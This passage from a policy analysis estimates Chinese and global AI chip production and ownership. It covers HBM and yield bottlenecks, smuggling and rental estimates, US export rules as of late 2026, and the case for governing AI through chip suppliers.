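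Comparing types of tool is more informative, because subsidies have supported many types of Chinese chip equipment while export controls have concentrated on tools for advanced chips. If controls mattered most, Chinese firms should have gained most in the restricted types. In CSET's figures, China's largest gain was 24 points in machines that test simple analog and power components, which are largely exempt from the controls, compared with 9 points in dry etching. This suggests that Chinese toolmakers can advance quickly without export controls. But the market for those testing machines is tiny and the technology is much easier, so the comparison is weak evidence of what would have happened in etching without controls.

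The best evidence would come from comparing two Chinese fabs that make similar chips and receive similar subsidies, only one of which is on the American list. The two would differ mainly in their access to foreign tools, so if the listed fab switched to Chinese machines sooner, the controls would be the likely reason. The difference would still understate the controls' full effect, because a fab that fears being listed next may switch as well. The House committee has the toolmakers' sales to individual customers, which could show when each fab reduced its foreign purchases. Researchers would also need the Chinese toolmakers' sales to the same fabs, and neither set of records is public.

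## From the map to AI compute: how many chips a country can make or obtain

Export controls on tools and memory are meant to limit China's computing power for AI, but the shares on the Rubin map can't show how much it has. They leave out the size of the market, and each describes a single input, whereas output depends on whichever input runs out first. Counting chips isn't enough either, because one AI chip can be more than ten times as powerful as another.

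### Three limits on output

The number of AI chips a country can make in a month is the smallest of three numbers:

packages = min(W × d × y / n, H / h, P).

Logic dies limit the number of packages to Wdy/n, where W is the number of wafers, d the number of dies on each wafer, y the yield and n the number of dies in each package. Memory limits it to H/h, where H is the supply of HBM stacks and h the number of stacks in each package. The advanced packaging plants can handle P packages.

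Suppose a country's fabs process 10,000 12-inch wafers a month for AI chips. The quantities in this example are invented, but NVIDIA's Blackwell chips do combine two large dies with eight HBM stacks.

1. A 12-inch wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², equal to 88 dies of 800 mm² each. Dies at the round edge are incomplete, which leaves about 64 per wafer, or 640,000 a month.
2. At a yield of 50%, 320,000 of them work.
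3. With two dies in each package, that is enough for 160,000 packages.
4. With eight stacks in each, those packages need 1.28 million HBM stacks.

If the packaging plants can handle 180,000 packages a month, yield and HBM supply decide which input sets the limit:

| Yield | HBM stacks a month | Limit from logic | Limit from HBM | Output | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 million | 160,000 | 200,000 | 160,000 | Logic dies |
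| 80% | 1.6 million | 256,000 | 200,000 | 180,000 | Packaging |
| 50% | 0.4 million | 160,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | HBM |
| 80% | 0.4 million | 256,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | HBM |

With only 0.4 million memory stacks, a higher yield of logic dies would not increase the number of finished chips. Yield could fall to 16% before logic dies became the limit. A government that wants to reduce a rival's output should therefore find out which input is scarcest, since restricting any other input may have no effect for years.

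Yield depends on die size because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, y = e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per mm² and A is the die's area in mm². In an example from the research institute Epoch AI, a process that yields 70% for a 137 mm² phone chip would yield 12% for an 800 mm² die. Huawei has reduced the dies in its Ascend AI chips from about 665 mm² to about 400 mm². At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, the formula gives about 14 good dies per wafer at the old size and 50 at the new one, which is more than twice the total area of working silicon.

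JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, while TSMC needs about three at similar nodes (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*). Much of a year's Ascend output therefore comes from wafers started the year before.

### What China can make

The most detailed open estimate is Epoch's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026). It expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and divides them by where their memory comes from:

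| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory instead of HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | HBM stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The formula shows why Epoch counts memory instead of wafers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) includes a scenario in which Ascends use up to 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month. At 143 dies of 400 mm² per wafer, a 40% yield and two dies per chip, that would be enough for almost 7 million chips a year, but Chinese HBM is enough for only 240,000. HBM would still be the limit with a tenth as many wafers.

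But half of the 2026 total contains no HBM. The formula assumes that every chip needs the same inputs, whereas Huawei designed the 950PR without HBM, for the part of running a model that depends least on fast memory. Huawei can therefore make far more of these chips, although they do fewer jobs well.

Epoch compares different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s, and NVIDIA's estimated 5.9 million equal 23 million. Huawei's output therefore has less than 4% of the computing power of NVIDIA's, or 6% using the high end of Epoch's range for Huawei and the low end for NVIDIA.

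These are rated speeds, and actual performance can be lower. Epoch's total implies that a 910C counts as about 0.8 of an H100, but researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek put it at 0.6, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Using the 0.6 figure would lower Huawei's total by about 9%.

Other estimates of Huawei's output are close, partly because they use the same information. SemiAnalysis estimated 507,000 chips in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Epoch notes that its 2026 figure matches a press report of Huawei's own expectations. But Epoch's figure includes 750,000 of the 950PR chips, a number that also comes from a report of Huawei's plans, so the match is weak confirmation.

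Estimates for the rest of the industry differ more. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips, apparently in 2025, which is twice Huawei's number. Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the computing power China produces. Both can be right if the other companies' chips are on average about a quarter as powerful as Huawei's. One of these companies, Cambricon, aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, but it also depends on scarce HBM and its foundry's yield, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

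Epoch estimates that in 2028 Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM alone, or 1% of NVIDIA's output. Smuggling in ten times that much HBM would raise this to only 11%. Huawei's weaker chips would by then limit it almost as much as its shortage of memory. NVIDIA would have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026, and would get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, up from 2.7 times. Measured by memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a model can respond, Huawei's 2028 output would be 3.2% of NVIDIA's instead of 1%.

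### Who owns the world's AI chips

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s. Five American companies owned over 70% of it, and Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5%.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips sold from sellers' reported revenue and typical prices, then divided them among buyers. NVIDIA has said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch used analysts' estimates to split that half. It then compared the results with each buyer's capital spending. For example, it raised its estimate of Meta's share from 11% to 13% because the lower figure implied that NVIDIA chips were a shrinking part of Meta's spending during an AI boom.

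These figures count chips by owner rather than by user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes it to cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. The count of Chinese chips excludes smuggled chips and includes only one Chinese chipmaker, Huawei.

In October 2026, Epoch published a second estimate based on customs records, which are useful here because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that, by this estimate, the United States received 72% of the new computing power supplied between 2022 and June 2026, and China received about 10%. China's share of the chips was higher, at 18%, because it received less powerful ones.

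China's share is about twice as large in the customs estimate as in the ownership estimate. Smuggling could explain much of the difference, since Epoch separately estimates that smuggled chips equal about 3% of the world total. The two estimates also cover different periods, and customs records track where chips go rather than who owns them. Because the estimates measure different things, their similar American figures don't confirm each other.

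Satellite images provide a separate check on large sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Analysts can estimate power use from the buildings and cooling equipment in the images, but they can't see which chips are inside.

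### American rules in December 2026

The American rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. NVIDIA's newer B300 has a TPP of about 54,000.

| Delivery | Rule |
|---|---|
| To China, chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, or memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s or more | Licence, normally refused |
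| To China, advanced chips below both limits, such as the H200 | Licence, decided case by case |
| To a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, in any country | Licence |
| To Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence, except for American companies that meet reporting requirements |
| To any data centre that gives such Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total | Licence, decided case by case |

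The limits in the first two rows come from Forkast and date from January 2026. Exports under the second row must also meet several conditions, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. For example, a laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and shipments to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive.

The last two rows date from 19 November 2026. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that the limit of 12 million TPP covers direct and indirect access, including through linked data centres. This limit equals about 760 H100s, while developers use tens of thousands of chips to train the largest models. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, and commercial recommender systems are exempt, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips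 Abroad*.

The rule's licence requirement applies to the delivery of chips, although some summaries say that the rule treats remote access as an export. An operator that ignores the deadline risks losing future deliveries, which matters less to one that already has all the chips it needs.

### What China obtains from abroad

Legal imports are the best-documented source of chips. China bought about 1.5 million of NVIDIA's H20 chips before the US government restricted them in April 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Those chips amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although ChinaTalk says the H20 is arguably better than the H100 for running models because of its fast memory.

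Export licences are a poor guide to how many chips arrive. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Washington approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for China, about a quarter of the number requested, according to *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026). An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100, so the approved chips roughly equal Huawei's whole output for 2026. But none of them had shipped by 11 May. China was also restricting imports, and in August it let in only a limited number, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

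NVIDIA then reported $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre sales to China for the quarter to 25 October, and said in November that it had stopped shipping. Press reports said about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. Even at the H20's average price of about $12,000, $2.4 billion would pay for only 200,000 chips, so most of the chips in Hong Kong must have been sold in another quarter or not yet counted as sales. The number that reached Chinese data centres is still unclear.

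**Smuggled chips** are much harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods:

- Count the chips that indictments and journalists say went missing, then adjust for false allegations and undetected cases. Epoch assumes that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, but the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. This gives a median of 530,000.
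- Multiply the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each sells, then add chips that bypass these sellers. This gives a median of 700,000.

The first method depends heavily on two cases. Alleged diversions through employees of the server maker Supermicro and through the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed make up about 83% of the chips in Epoch's list and almost 90% of their computing power. Epoch therefore allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

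ChinaTalk earlier estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, and CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS model, so their similar results are not fully independent evidence. SemiAnalysis has a higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If that is the power use of whole data centres, at about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, it equals roughly 1.1 million H100s. The estimate may also include chips that arrived in 2026.

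Customs records also suggest that chips may be smuggled into China through Malaysia. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction, because a smuggler has to hide the shipment from Malaysian officials, but the importer can declare it in China, where selling restricted chips is legal. The gap alone proves little, since large mismatches are common in trade data.

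**Rented computing power** leaves the fewest traces, because no goods enter China and cloud companies seldom name their customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that customers worldwide could rent at most about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. If Chinese companies rented a tenth of that, they would add about 900,000 H100-equivalents, almost half of the roughly 2 million that Epoch thinks China has, including smuggled chips.

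Licence applications show that Chinese companies want computing power abroad. In five applications, NVIDIA asked to send more than 1.1 million chips to ByteDance, TikTok and Alibaba Cloud sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and American officials returned all five without a decision. The November rule requires due diligence that should give the US government better information about who rents computing power and what they rent, but the government has no obligation to publish that information.

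### Governing AI through chip suppliers

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for using chips to govern AI. They argue that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large AI data centres are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to deliver chips, chips are easy to count, and very few companies can make them. Governments can therefore use chips to see who is developing powerful AI, steer resources towards some uses or developers, and enforce rules.

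The estimates above support part of this argument. Epoch could estimate most of the world's AI chips from the accounts of five companies, which would be impossible if hundreds of companies made the chips. But concentration among suppliers helps much less after the first sale. The top of Epoch's range for smuggled chips is more than five times the bottom, even though almost all of these chips came from one company. A register of each chip's owner would narrow the range only if owners reported resales honestly or inspectors checked.

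**Chips already sold** are unaffected when a supplier refuses new orders, but their share of the world's AI computing capacity shrinks quickly while the industry grows. That capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If that continued for two years, the chips sold by the end of 2025 would provide less than a tenth of the total. But they could still train any model they can train today, so their shrinking share helps only if the aim is to preserve a lead.

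**More efficient models** weaken controls in a similar way, because they need fewer chips for any given capability. A fixed limit such as 12 million TPP will therefore allow increasingly powerful systems unless regulators keep lowering it. DeepSeek's R1 model led many people to reassess China's position in January 2025, and NVIDIA lost more than $600 billion of market value in a day, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. But efficiency need not close the gap between countries, since a company with more chips can use the same improvements. Hardware also still matters. DeepSeek tried to train a later model on Ascends and went back to NVIDIA chips when it could not complete the training, according to Epoch.

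New suppliers are a more lasting problem. Washington can't order Huawei or Cambricon to report their customers, and every restriction on NVIDIA gives Chinese buyers another reason to help these companies improve. Huawei's output is less than 4% of NVIDIA's, still too small to undermine a monitoring system based on American suppliers. But a system meant to last into the 2030s would probably need China's agreement.

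Control of AI computing power by a few companies or states can itself be dangerous. The five largest American owners increased their share from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Licensing could strengthen them further, because large companies can afford the paperwork and the November rule makes exceptions for American ones. Licensing also gives the US government wide discretion. It approved 150,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent under a policy it had reversed only months before, and it could use the same power to favour friendly companies or pressure allies.

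Sastry and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend safeguards, such as leaving small users alone, protecting privacy and reviewing the controls regularly. These limit ordinary misuse, but they depend on the government that holds the power to follow them. If it doesn't, other countries have little protection, because the concentration of supply that makes chips easy to govern also leaves buyers without another supplier.
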